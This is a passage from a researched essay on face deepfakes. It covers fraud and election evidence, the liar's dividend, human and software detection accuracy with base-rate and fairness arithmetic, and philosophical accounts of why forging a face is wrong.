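| UK Finance | Accounts that lost money to authorised payment fraud | 248,070 cases, £576m (2025) | No |
| Hong Kong Legislative Council | Scams that police recognise as deepfake-related | None (January–May 2026) | Partly; fake voices count too |
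| Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre, via CP24 | Reported cryptocurrency investment fraud | C$103m (January to mid-July 2025) | No |

Two other often-cited official bodies do not fill the gap. Europol, the EU's police agency, discusses AI-assisted fraud in its threat assessments, which are intelligence analysis and not a tally of losses. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime office, asked banks in November 2024 to include a set keyword in any suspicious-activity report about a suspected deepfake. The keyword makes it possible to count these reports, but the total would only measure banks' suspicions.

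### Why detections are not losses

The highest growth figures come from companies that sell identity checks. In June 2024 a Hong Kong legislator asked about a study that had found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the city in a year. The police had recorded three cases since the beginning of 2023. Both figures can be correct, because a tenfold rise may start from very few cases, and the study, which also ranked the financial-technology industry's rate of deepfake identity fraud, probably counted attempts that identity-checking software had flagged.

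Entrust, another company in this business, has also reported a rise in detections, of 165%. Suppose, using invented figures, that criminals submit 10,000 forged faces to a company's clients in each of two years. The company's software catches 30% of them in the first year and, after an upgrade, 79.5% in the second. Detections rise by 165%, from 3,000 to 7,950, while successful forgeries fall from 7,000 to 2,050. Detections would also rise if the company signed up more clients, even if each client faced the same number of attacks.

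A real rise in attacks probably also explains some of the increase in detections, given how cheap the tools have become. To find out how much, a reader would need the number of checks, the share of attacks that the software misses and a measure of what successful attackers took. The company cannot observe the misses directly, because a forgery that the software accepts looks like an ordinary customer.

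Fraud attempts and losses can grow at very different rates. BioCatch, which sells fraud-detection software, reports in the foreword to UK Finance's figures that scam attempts at nine financial institutions rose 62% in 2025. Across the British industry, authorised fraud cases rose 7% and losses 19% that year. UK Finance does not count failed attempts as cases. BioCatch also warns about deepfakes at account opening and "selfie injections", but gives no figure for either.

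### Have forged faces changed elections?

There is little evidence that deepfakes have a large effect on votes. According to *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021), the publicly known cases before the 2020 US election were isolated or anecdotal, despite repeated warnings. In one, an Italian satirical programme showed a deepfake of the politician Matteo Renzi insulting colleagues. Many viewers took the clip as real as it spread online.

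*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined cases from elections around the world in 2024. In half of them, the makers did not intend to deceive anyone, and the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. This is decent evidence against the idea that AI transformed those campaigns. It is weaker evidence about whether any one video mattered, because the sample contains only cases that journalists had found and the method does not measure votes.

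Experiments show that people believe forged videos of politicians. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2021) showed 5,750 Americans a simulated news feed containing invented scandals about politicians. Up to half of the viewers believed a scandal in a deepfake video, but about as many believed the same scandal when they read it as a headline or heard it as a recording. Video therefore made the lie little more convincing, at least when people judged it straight after seeing it.

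Labels may reduce even that effect. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) tested labelled clips of Joe Biden, some genuine and some deepfakes in which he said, for example, that a politician sometimes has to lie to get elected. The 204 participants later identified 93.8% of the deepfakes and 84.2% of the genuine clips correctly. But forgers won't label their own deepfakes, and the test was favourable because the small sample had just read the labels.

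None of these methods would detect a shift of half a percentage point in a close race. They give good reason to doubt that forged faces have swung elections by large margins, but they don't rule out small effects.

### When people doubt a genuine recording

The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. Gabon is the usual example of what doubt about a genuine video can do. President Ali Bongo had not appeared in public for months when a video of him came out around the start of 2019. Soldiers who believed it was a deepfake attempted a coup, and the president later confirmed that the video was real. It is hard to say how much the video contributed, because a president's long unexplained absence could prompt a coup on its own.

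A defendant can disrupt a trial by claiming that evidence is fake, even if the judges reject the claim. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers a commander at the International Criminal Court who faces a video of himself giving an unlawful order and replies that somebody cloned his voice. His claim can delay the trial and force the prosecution to pay for experts. The argument is plausible but conceptual, and the paper gives no count of how often this happens.

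*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a probability. Suppose a viewer believes that a share π of recordings are fabricated. A detector catches a fraction s of fakes and wrongly flags a fraction f of genuine recordings. A share σ of genuine recordings carry signed provenance data, which a forger cannot imitate. If a recording has no signature and the detector passes it, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is genuine:

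P = (1 − π)(1 − σ)(1 − f) / [(1 − π)(1 − σ)(1 − f) + π(1 − s)]

The liar's dividend is 1 − P, where P is the probability that a recording is genuine if a detector has not flagged it. Suppose 10% of recordings are fake, and the detector flags 80% of fakes and 5% of genuine recordings. If nobody signs recordings, the dividend is about 2%, so a politician caught on video has little to gain by claiming the video is fake. If 90% of genuine recordings and no fakes are signed, the dividend on an unsigned recording rises to about 19%, because a missing signature has become suspicious. A bystander who films an abuse on an old phone that cannot sign recordings would then be easier to dismiss than today. The model shows how a rational viewer would reason, but it is not evidence that viewers reason this way.

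The best evidence on actual viewers comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. The experiments presented real scandals about politicians and varied the politician's hypothetical response. Claiming that the story was misinformation won back more support than apologising or staying silent when participants had read about the scandal, but mostly failed when they had watched it on video. That is reassuring, but the experiments took place before convincing fake video was common, and people who have since seen a good one may be more willing to believe such a denial.

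## Can people or software tell a forged face from a real one?

The ABN AMRO scheme was exposed by an obvious mistake, a man's selfie attached to a woman's identity document. Most forged faces come with no such clue. In experiments that mix photographs of real faces with generated ones, most people do about as well as they would by guessing, and sometimes worse. Software does far better than people on forgeries like those in its training data but often does badly on others.

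### People looking at invented faces

Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, showed 315 paid participants one face at a time and asked whether it was real or synthetic. The faces came from a set of 400 generated by StyleGAN2, a leading GAN face generator at the time, and 400 photographs of real people matched for age, race, gender and overall appearance. Participants got 48.2% right, where guessing would get 50%. Another 219 people, who first learned about common flaws in synthetic faces and received feedback after every image, got 59.0% right.

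A third group of 223 people rated the faces for trustworthiness, and the synthetic faces scored 7.7% higher on average. Smiling doesn't explain the difference, since the real faces smiled more often, according to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces*.

Those results are now mainly of historical interest, because the generators have improved. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used the successor, StyleGAN3, to compare ordinary people with super-recognisers, who score exceptionally well on tests of remembering and matching real faces. When participants saw one face at a time, random guessing would have caught 50% of the synthetic faces. The 63 super-recognisers caught 41%, and two ordinary groups, each of about 60 people, caught 31% and 30%.

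These shares mix the ability to tell faces apart with the habit of answering "real" when unsure. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The score d′ is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of synthetic faces that a person calls fake, F is the share of real faces they call fake, and z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. A person who can't tell the difference calls both kinds fake equally often, so their d′ is 0 however suspicious they are. The super-recognisers averaged 0.02, which is about chance. The ordinary groups averaged −0.49 and −0.47, so they called real faces fake more often than synthetic ones.

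When Gray and colleagues put a real and a synthetic face side by side, super-recognisers picked the synthetic one 54% of the time, not reliably above the 50% expected from guessing. The groups with ordinary face-recognition ability picked it 42% of the time.

Training gave limited help. New participants had about five minutes of instruction on flaws such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, then practised on a few faces with feedback. Trained super-recognisers picked the synthetic face in 64% of pairs and trained ordinary people in 48%, so training raised ordinary people only to the level of guessing. The training also works only when the flaws are present, and a forger can discard pictures that have them.

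James Dunn of UNSW Sydney and his colleagues did discard them before testing 125 people, 36 of them super-recognisers. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026) reports that people of average ability did only slightly better than chance and were much more confident than their results justified. According to the study's abstract, *Too good to be true*, the super-recognisers were 15% ahead of a typical sample and 7% ahead of a more motivated one. They seem to have used a different cue, that synthetic faces are unusually average and symmetrical. Gray and colleagues suspect their own super-recognisers did worse because Dunn's team used faces made with the older StyleGAN2.

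Ordinary people have done better at spotting faces from another kind of generator, the diffusion model. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) showed 40 faces, for 2.75 seconds each, to 172 people aged 18 to 30. Half the faces were synthetic, made with Adobe Firefly. After studying a few labelled examples, participants got 65.5% right, against a chance level of 50%. Those who reported paying more attention to smooth skin did better, so these synthetic faces probably had a visible flaw that StyleGAN3's lacked.

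People probably do even worse than 65.5% outside the laboratory. The participants knew that some faces were fake and still leaned towards answering "real". Someone looking at a dating profile usually has no such warning.

### Faces people already know

People may fail to spot a forged picture of a real person even if they know what that person looks like. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*. They first had ChatGPT make invented faces, and 110 participants got 43% right, where chance was 50%. They then had it make new pictures of 100 celebrities, mostly Hollywood actors. A new group of 115 people got 52% right, which is not reliably different from chance.

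People more familiar with a celebrity were more likely to judge pictures of that celebrity genuine, whether real or generated, apparently because a familiar face is reassuring. Between the lowest and highest levels of familiarity, estimated accuracy rose from 59% to 79% on genuine photographs but fell from 34% to 29% on generated ones.

Reference photographs helped people more than memory did. When 127 people saw the doubtful picture between two photographs labelled as real, overall accuracy rose from 50% to 58%, and the share of generated pictures they caught rose from 32% to 56%. In the last experiment, 120 people saw three unlabelled pictures and had to say which one, if any, was generated. They were right 41% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four answers. A bank employee can also compare a selfie with the photograph on the identity document, but the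 forger may have made the selfie from that photograph.

All of these tests used still images. There is less evidence on video, but *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of studies that record where people look, describes one experiment with the same pattern. Viewers did best on real videos and worst on the most difficult deepfakes.

### How detection software works

A detector is usually a neural network that turns an image into a score. Developers train it on many genuine and forged images until its scores separate the two groups. Like face-matching software, it then needs a threshold for deciding which images to label as forged.

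A face pasted into an existing frame can leave visible evidence, such as a seam or light on the cheek that doesn't match the light on the neck. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that detection reached 93.7% on swaps from DeepFaceLab, which replaces only the face region. It reached 81.8% on SimSwap and 79.3% on FaceDancer, which generate the face and its surroundings together and so leave less of a seam.

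Other evidence lies in the relationships between pixels. Many generators make a small image and enlarge it. The crudest way to enlarge a row of pixels a, b, c is to repeat each one, giving a, a, b, b, c, c, so that every other difference between neighbours is zero. Real generators smooth this over, but some regularity can survive. Frequency analysis, which separates a picture into coarse and fine repeating patterns, can reveal it as an excess at particular fine scales. Cameras leave different regularities.

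Some checks work on video but not on a single selfie. Gazis and colleagues point out that a forged face can look right in each frame but be inconsistent between frames, for example in its shape or lighting. Software can also look for signs of life, such as the very slight change in skin colour with each heartbeat.

Compression destroys some of the evidence. It saves space by keeping the coarse patterns in a picture and rounding off the fine ones, which contain traces of enlargement. A messaging app that shrinks and recompresses a picture can therefore remove these traces without anyone intending to hide them.

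Detectors can also fail on forgeries from new generators. During training, a detector can learn any difference between the real and forged examples, including accidental ones. If all the forgeries came from a few GANs, it may learn the fingerprint of those GANs, which a diffusion model doesn't leave. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the field's apparent progress to such shortcuts.

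### Laboratory scores and scores in the wild

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on media that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024, either on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. The main measure is AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen forgery as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

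Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison with more recent clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms, and reported accuracy instead.

| Detector | Material | Laboratory | In the wild | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | AUC 0.96 | AUC 0.63 | Chandra and colleagues |
| FTCN | Video | AUC 0.87 | AUC 0.50 | Chandra and colleagues |
| NPR | Images | AUC 0.98 | AUC 0.53 | Chandra and colleagues |
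| DistilDIRE | Images | AUC 0.99 | AUC 0.52 | Chandra and colleagues |
| LAA-Net | Video | 99% accuracy | 69% accuracy | Yang and colleagues |

Chandra and colleagues report that the AUC of three image detectors fell by 45% on average. Because an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, the detectors lost over 90% of their advantage over chance.

Commercial products did better. The team tested the December 2024 versions of 22 models from seven suppliers, and the best reached 82% accuracy on images and 78% on video. Trained analysts disagreed with one another on fewer than 10% of items, which the team takes as a sign that 90% accuracy is achievable. But besides examining the items, the analysts searched for the original picture, traced sources and read fact-checkers' reports.

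People mostly submit pictures that they can't judge for themselves, so this collection is harder than an ordinary stream of images. A competent fraudster's forgeries are probably hard to detect too. The commercial results are two years old, and the newest of the eight detectors in Yang and colleagues' paper dates from 2024, so neither study shows how good the best current products are. Retraining clearly helps. Two of Chandra and colleagues' detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that looked like the output of diffusion models than on other videos. Retraining on part of the collection cut the gap to 5.4%.

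Ordinary editing also makes detectors less accurate. One detector's accuracy fell from 99.8% on its usual test videos to 65.8% when Yang and colleagues added a semi-transparent logo or text. The fake newscasts of Mark Carney presumably carried logos and captions like these. Heavy skin smoothing by a beauty filter raised one of another detector's two error rates from 27.1% to 39.3%. The paper's table labels that rate as missed forgeries, but its discussion describes more false alarms on genuine faces, which fits the other figures better. If the table's labels are swapped, an honest applicant whose phone automatically smooths skin is more likely to be flagged as fake.

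A forger can also alter an image to defeat a detector. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test by Sumsub in which simple changes to image quality defeated most open-source detectors. *VendorBench-100* (2026) cites studies in which adversarial perturbations, changes to the pixels designed to mislead a particular kind of software, defeated detectors that otherwise performed well.

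### What an alert is worth

Suppose 100,000 people apply for accounts and 100 of them use forged faces. A detector catches 95% of forgeries and wrongly flags 2% of genuine faces. It flags 95 forgeries and 1,998 genuine people, so only 4.5% of its alerts are correct. In general, if π is the share of applications with forged faces, s the share of forgeries that the detector catches and f its false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are correct is

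πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]

Catching every forgery would raise the share of alerts that are correct only from 4.5% to 4.8%. To make half the alerts correct, the supplier would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%.

The same arithmetic applies to benchmark results. In Chandra and colleagues' test, the best commercial image detector caught 71% of the fakes, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake. But roughly 63% of the test images were fake, which implies that the detector wrongly flagged about 1.2% of the real ones. Among the 100,000 applicants, it would catch 71 of the 100 forgers and flag about 1,200 honest people, so about 6% of its alerts would be correct (between 4% and 11%, allowing for rounding in the published figures).

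A bank that automatically refused everyone the first detector flagged would turn away 21 honest people for every forger it stopped. Honest applicants would also struggle to correct the mistake, since a second selfie taken on the same phone may well get the same result.

Having an employee review the alerts would help, but many errors would remain. Suppose the employee judges 65% of both real and forged faces correctly, about what Ivory and colleagues' participants managed overall. The employee would still reject 699 honest people and let through 33 of the 95 detected forgers. About 8% of the rejections would be correct. An alert is more useful if it triggers a different kind of check, such as reading the passport chip or asking the applicant to come to a branch. That would inconvenience about 2% of applicants, which would probably be acceptable to a bank.

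The detector is much more useful when there is already reason for suspicion. If half the pictures examined were forged, 98% of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

### Who gets the false alarms

False alarms affect some groups more than others. *FYC* (2026) cites an audit by Trinh and Liu in which a detector wrongly flagged 14.0% of genuine women's faces and 7.7% of genuine men's faces. If the 99,900 honest applicants were half women and half men, those rates would produce 6,993 false alarms for women and 3,846 for men. The audit dates from 2021, so current products may have smaller or different gaps.

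*Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that the same audit found sizeable gaps between racial groups, and that a separate 2021 analysis found that detectors performed worse on darker skin. Chandra and colleagues found no significant difference by skin colour among image detectors, but those detectors performed so close to chance that a difference would have been hard to detect. For age, the clearest evidence concerns the training data. *Age-Diverse Deepfake Dataset* (2025) describes an evaluation that found several popular datasets unbalanced by age, sex and skin colour, and notes that detectors trained on unbalanced data score lower on underrepresented groups.

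Good averages can hide these gaps. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026), a collection of talking-head videos balanced across demographic groups, describes a common measure that compares the share of forgeries caught and the share of genuine faces passed in each group, and reports the largest gap. By this measure, *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (2026) finds a gap of 8.3% between skin tones for one standard detector, although average AUC in the field usually exceeds 98%. Two detectors designed to be fair still had gaps of 12.1% and 9.5% between groups defined by sex and skin tone together. The paper attributes the gaps to detectors responding to skin texture in general, whether or not the picture is forged.

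The paper's own method cuts the combined gap to 1.46%, so developers can reduce the problem, at least on a benchmark. But the wrong measure can hide the problem. An alternative measure, demographic parity, requires only that the detector flag the same share of each group. A detector that flagged 2% of men and 2% of women would satisfy it even if nearly all the flagged men were forgers and nearly all the flagged women were honest.

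### What a rule may assume about detection

A detector's alert is a fair reason to investigate, but rules shouldn't treat it as proof, especially in mass screening, where most alerts will be wrong. Requiring human review protects applicants only if the reviewer has evidence besides the picture.

An accuracy figure means little unless the rule also specifies the kind of material, the false alarm rate and the error rates for different groups. Suppliers would have to repeat the test regularly, because a good result on last year's generators may not hold for this year's. Romero-Moreno's *Deepfake detection in generative AI* (2025) also argues for detectors that can explain their results and for combining detection with provenance data. An explanation would give a refused applicant something specific to dispute, but it wouldn't make the alert more accurate.

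Most people can't reliably recognise a good invented face, even when a researcher has warned them that some of the faces are fake. Believing one is therefore poor evidence of carelessness, and a rule should not assume that a careful person would have noticed.

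## Why is it wrong to forge a face?

People fooled by a good forged face are seldom careless, so the blame belongs with whoever made or used it. The man who blended his own face with strangers' passport photographs at ABN AMRO lied to a bank, used people's documents without asking and opened accounts that helped other criminals steal. But many people would object to remaking a stranger's face even if none of those things happened. Philosophers disagree about whether that objection is sound and what supports it.

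### A forgery that nobody ever sees

The philosopher Carl Öhman devised a case that is central to the disagreement. In it, A posts pictures and videos of herself online, and B uses them to make a pornographic deepfake of her with a deep-learning program. The technology guarantees that B can't share the file and that nobody else, including A, will ever learn it exists. Öhman thinks most people would say that B is doing something wrong, and Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, agrees.

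It is hard to explain why B's deepfake is wrong without also condemning sexual fantasies, which most people accept. Philosophical Disquisitions (2020) discusses this puzzle, which Öhman named the pervert's dilemma. Like a fantasy, B's deepfake draws only on pictures that anyone could look at, and A's life goes on as before. The extra effort B made doesn't separate the two, because an elaborate fantasy also takes effort and software has made deepfakes almost effortless. Only the deepfake could leak, but Öhman's conditions rule that out.

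No real file meets those conditions, so we can't use the case to judge how dangerous private deepfakes are. But it separates making a forged face from anything done with it later, so anyone who thinks B wrongs A has to think that making the face is itself wrong.

### Harm

On the simplest view, forging a face is wrong when it hurts somebody. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron listed the possible harms in an influential 2019 article. As Kirkpatrick summarises them, forgers exploit, blackmail and intimidate people, or make them appear to say or endorse things they never did, and the victims lose money, reputation or peace of mind. Chesney and Citron also count damage to society, such as manipulated elections. Diakopoulos and Johnson, writing about deepfakes in election campaigns, likewise include distorted public debate and lost trust in democratic institutions.

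This view easily explains what is wrong with nearly all the fraud. The woman in Sault Ste. Marie lost about C$900,000 after seeing an advert with Mark Carney's face, and nobody needs a theory of likeness to see why that was wrong. On this view, people who make harmless deepfakes are also not at fault. A teacher who shows a class a labelled deepfake to explain the technique hurts nobody. If somebody later spreads the clip without the explanation, Kirkpatrick puts the fault in the spreading, not in the teacher's making of it.

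A forged face can harm someone even when nobody is deceived. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini, 2020) quotes a Reddit user who, in January 2018, asked for a sexual deepfake of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov with another man, in protest at the persecution of gay people in Chechnya. "Everyone will know it's fake, but his reputation will be done," the user wrote. Nobody seems to have made the video. *Video on demand* (Harris, 2021) explains that it could have worked because viewers who know a video is fake may still come to associate the person with what it shows.

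The view is weaker on harm to society. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the evidence, describes much of the writing on this as speculation, and researchers have found little effect on votes so far. If political deepfakes were wrong only because they swung elections, hardly any would be wrong, though the politician in the video could still object to the damage to their reputation.

Öhman's case is the hardest one for the view that every wrong is explained by harm, because A loses nothing. Someone who holds this view must either say that B did nothing wrong or find a less obvious harm. Harris suggests that even though B won't believe the video, making and watching it may strengthen B's habit of seeing A as a sexual object, probably more than imagining the same scene would. Kirkpatrick answers with a variation in which a program picks A at random from a collection of public photographs,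 and B never learns whose face it used. Nobody's attitude to A changes, yet B still seems to have wronged her.

Few people who make deepfakes resemble the second B. The man who sent a forger 491 photographs of one woman's face, for example, knew who she was. Harris's answer therefore covers most private deepfakes, provided that a change in B's attitude counts as harm to A even if the two never meet. That assumption is doubtful, and Kirkpatrick rejects it.

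### Damage to what people can know

A fake newscast can also harm people who lose no money to it, if it leaves them less able to learn from real newscasts. Rini starts from testimony, meaning what people learn from being told. Relying on testimony is reasonable because speakers who lie, or who talk about things they don't understand, risk their reputations. Recordings raise that risk. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, and then she released a recording from her phone. Fukuda said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, but he soon had to resign. More often, Rini thinks, recordings encourage honesty without anyone playing them, because a speaker who may have been recorded has a reason to tell the truth. She calls this an epistemic backstop.

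Today Fukuda could say that somebody had cloned his voice. Rini mainly fears that such disputes will teach people to doubt all recordings, even if few viewers ever fall for a fake. She explains the loss by comparing photographs with paintings. Leo von Klenze's painting of a temple at Agrigento in Sicily puzzled her, because she had been there and something looked wrong. A photograph showed her that he had painted the temple from an angle that doesn't exist. Photographs have let people see for themselves what was there, without relying on a painter's word. If viewers must first decide whether to trust whoever made a recording, the recording becomes one more piece of testimony and can no longer settle disputes between witnesses.

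Rini argues that deepfakes threaten testimony more than doctored photographs do, which people have known about for decades while still trusting testimony. Moving pictures feel more like reality than stills, so losing faith in them would be a bigger shock, and propagandists can produce fake videos in bulk. She also points out that people have until now used video to resolve doubts. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign said that no camera had caught its manager grabbing a reporter's arm, but journalists then found two videos, from different angles, that showed it. The videos were convincing because nobody could have faked both overnight. When a photograph looked suspicious, people could also ask for the video. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Rini said that video might be the last such fallback: "It's not clear to me that there's a ledge after this one."

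Don Fallis, in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), makes the loss a matter of degree. He uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of information, on which a signal carries information about an event by changing the event's probability. In Skyrms's measure, the information that a video carries in favour of an event is

I = log₂ [P(event | video) / P(event)]

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a minister took a bribe (the figures here are invented). If the minister did, there is a 50% chance that a video of it surfaces. If not, there is a 0.1% chance that somebody fakes one. A video then raises the probability of the bribe from 10% to 98% and gives the viewer 3.3 bits of information. If cheap tools raise the chance of a fake to 10%, the same video raises the probability only to 36% and gives the viewer 1.8 bits, even if it is genuine.

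Harris's later paper *Real Fakes* adds that fakes can deprive people of knowledge without causing any false beliefs. Philosophers illustrate this with a driver in a region full of barn fronts with no barns behind them. The driver happens to look at the only real barn and thinks "that's a barn", which is true only by luck.

The critics accept that fakes do some damage but dispute how much. In *Video on demand*, Harris argues that a video's power as evidence depends on its source as well as its content. In the example, the chance of a fake may be 10% for an anonymous clip, but if a newspaper that checks its footage would publish a fake only 0.1% of the time, the clip on its website still carries 3.3 bits of information. People who trust the right sources would then lose little. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, notes that this reply would not satisfy Rini, because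 a video that is only as reliable as its publisher has already become testimony.

Habgood-Coote argues instead that viewers never relied on the camera alone. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it. Someone who believes a news photograph relies on a profession that punishes manipulation as misconduct, which is why Photoshop didn't ruin photojournalism. Deepfakes weaken recordings as evidence to the extent that people get away with breaking the norms against manipulation. This gives the clearest account of how a deceptive forger wrongs the public. The forger benefits from a practice that works only because other people follow its rules, which is wrong whether or not anyone's trust can be shown to have fallen.

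Atencia-Linares and Artiga, in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022), reply to Fallis with an example from biology. Some harmless milk snakes have the coloured bands of venomous coral snakes, and predators avoid both. If the harmless snakes became too common, predators would stop avoiding banded snakes, so even the mimics need the signal to be reliable. Signals also survive because faking some of them is difficult or uses up resources, because sender and receiver often want the same thing, and because animals sometimes punish cheats. How much fakery a signal can survive depends on how much harm being fooled does. For example, a bank that earns €100 from each honest online customer and loses €5,000 to each forger gains from accepting selfies as long as fewer than about 2% of the customers it accepts are forgers.

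That is a good reason to expect recordings and selfies to stay useful, but it is no defence of the forger. A single forger has no reason to hold back for the sake of the others, and the bank and its honest customers pay for the checks that keep forgers below 2%. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, challenges both Rini and Fallis and doubts that deepfakes are especially good at producing believable political lies.

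Whoever is right about the scale, the argument from knowledge does not apply to Öhman's case. Nobody sees B's file, so it misleads nobody and makes no other video less trustworthy. The argument applies better to a passport photograph that two accomplices have blended from their own faces. Both accomplices agreed to the picture, but the official who relies on the passport can still object to being misled.

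### Control over how others see you

Adrienne de Ruiter argues that deepfakes are morally suspect but not always wrong. She asks whether the person shown would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. The first question matters most to her because a person's face and voice are so close to their identity. She calls a deepfake made without consent "digital persona plagiarism", a violation of the right to decide how one appears in digital media.

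Story and Jenkins reach a similar conclusion by considering relationships. People show different sides of themselves to an employer, a friend and a lover, and so decide what kind of relationship to have with each. Someone who knowingly spreads a false picture of a person without consent interferes with those decisions. Story and Jenkins consider this wrong in itself, though other reasons might outweigh it. Their argument explains what Carney could complain of, and it also applies to the Dutch tenants, whom ABN AMRO mistook for its customers.

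On this view, B's private deepfake is a different case, because it doesn't change anyone's picture of A. Story and Jenkins accept the consequence, finding it "not obvious" that making such a deepfake and keeping it private is inherently wrong. Kirkpatrick thinks de Ruiter's account also fails here. De Ruiter may have a reply, since A would certainly object to the video. But if A's objection matters because portrayals shape how other people see her, that reason doesn't apply to a video only B sees.

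Kirkpatrick gives another counterexample, in which the forger does share the video. A forger films a body double copying, frame by frame, a scene that a pornographic actor performed, then puts the actor's face on the double. Viewers learn nothing false about the actor, and the original is already public with the actor's consent. Kirkpatrick thinks the forger still wrongs the actor, and that an account based on social identity can't explain why. This case is less persuasive than Öhman's, because an actor who sells scenes has an ordinary financial interest in preventing copies.

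Privacy doesn't explain why B acted wrongly either. A published the photographs herself, the deepfake discloses no facts about her, and nobody sees it. One traditional kind of privacy violation is taking someone's name or likeness for one's own advantage. This fits impersonation fraud well, but Kirkpatrick doubts that it covers deepfakes made to harass someone or to amuse the maker.

Öhman's own solution is to consider the deepfake in its social context. Whether a woman may break a strike depends on whether we consider her as a citizen, a union member or a mother with hungry children, and for some questions one of these descriptions is the relevant one. B's deepfake is no worse than a fantasy when considered alone, but it helps reduce women as a group to sexual objects when considered as part of a practice in which mostly men make sexual videos of women without their consent. This also explains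 why a sexual deepfake of a famous actress seems worse than one of a powerful male politician.

Kirkpatrick accepts much of this but thinks it explains how serious the wrong is, not what it consists of. He suspects that most people would still say B had wronged A if A were a rich, white, heterosexual Western man. It is also hard to say why B in particular should have held back, since Öhman grants that the practice would be just as harmful with one video fewer. Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, argues that people who accept online sex work can't consistently judge pornographic deepfakes worse than other deepfakes. Öhman's approach could answer this objection because it attributes the extra wrong to the treatment of women, not to the sexual content. But it doesn't cover a fake finance chief or a doctored selfie.

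### Authority over one's own face

Kirkpatrick begins with wrongs that hurt nobody. A trespasser who walks through someone's garden wrongs the owner even if he damages nothing, and a person who secretly photographs a friend after promising not to wrongs the friend. Following the philosopher David Owens, he explains that people have an interest in deciding what others may do, in addition to their interest in what happens to them. The garden's owner has an interest in deciding who may come in, even when a visitor would do no damage.

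On this view, people have the same kind of interest in their faces. Software can now use a face to generate new performances, and the person it belongs to should decide whether anyone may use it that way. B therefore wrongs A by making the deepfake, even though A's pictures were public, because publishing a picture doesn't give permission for every use of it.

Kirkpatrick supports this with the example of a man who is owed £50. The man steals the debtor's chequebook, forges a cheque for exactly £50 and cashes it. He gets only what he was owed, but he has wronged the debtor, who alone had the authority to write the cheque. Someone who forges a face likewise makes a person appear to do something they didn't decide to do. An "AI-generated" label stops viewers from being misled, but the person depicted is still wronged, just as forging a signature is wrong even if the bank spots it.

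Such a right might forbid far too much. People show hairdressers photographs of strangers, paint celebrities from press pictures and draw rude cartoons of politicians, all without permission. Kirkpatrick distinguishes depiction from simulation. A painter interprets the subject and so makes a statement about that person, whereas a deepfake program processes the person's own biometric data to produce what looks like that person acting. A fantasy, even one prompted by a yearbook photograph, stays in the mind, while B's file exists outside it.

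It isn't clear that this distinction is drawn in the right place. A skilled retoucher can produce by hand the same picture that B's software generates. If that is equally wrong, the wrong lies in the false performance and not in the algorithm, and Kirkpatrick's idea that each person alone authors their own acts suggests the same. The distinction also treats cases that seem alike differently. Under it, an animator may draw a politician saying something ridiculous, but someone who makes the same joke with a clearly labelled deepfake needs the politician's permission.

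Kirkpatrick acknowledges how much his argument depends on the reader's reaction to Öhman's case. Almost everyone condemns the rape of an unconscious person who never learns of it, which is philosophers' usual example of a grave wrong without harm. But some people see a private deepfake as no more than a fantasy aided by technology. Kirkpatrick calls this a "genuine intuition stalemate" and aims only to explain what is wrong with B's act to people who already think it is wrong.

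Öhman offers no data for his claim about what most people think. Le and Döring (2026), in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, analysed Reddit discussions started by perpetrators, victims and bystanders. Some replies supported victims or reflected on the morality, while others played down the harm or admired the technology. Reddit users aren't a representative sample and weren't judging Öhman's case, but reactions clearly differ even when the victim is real and may know about the deepfake.

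If B wrongs A, authority is the best explanation so far. The argument that B wrongs A at all is much weaker, because it relies mainly on an intuition that some people don't share. This matters little for judging fraud. Impersonation fraud hurts people, deceives them and uses a face without permission, so all of these views except the one about gender condemn it.

### When the face is nobody's

An invented face has no owner who could object, so some of the accounts above do not apply to it. Any wrong that remains depends on what the forger does with the face.

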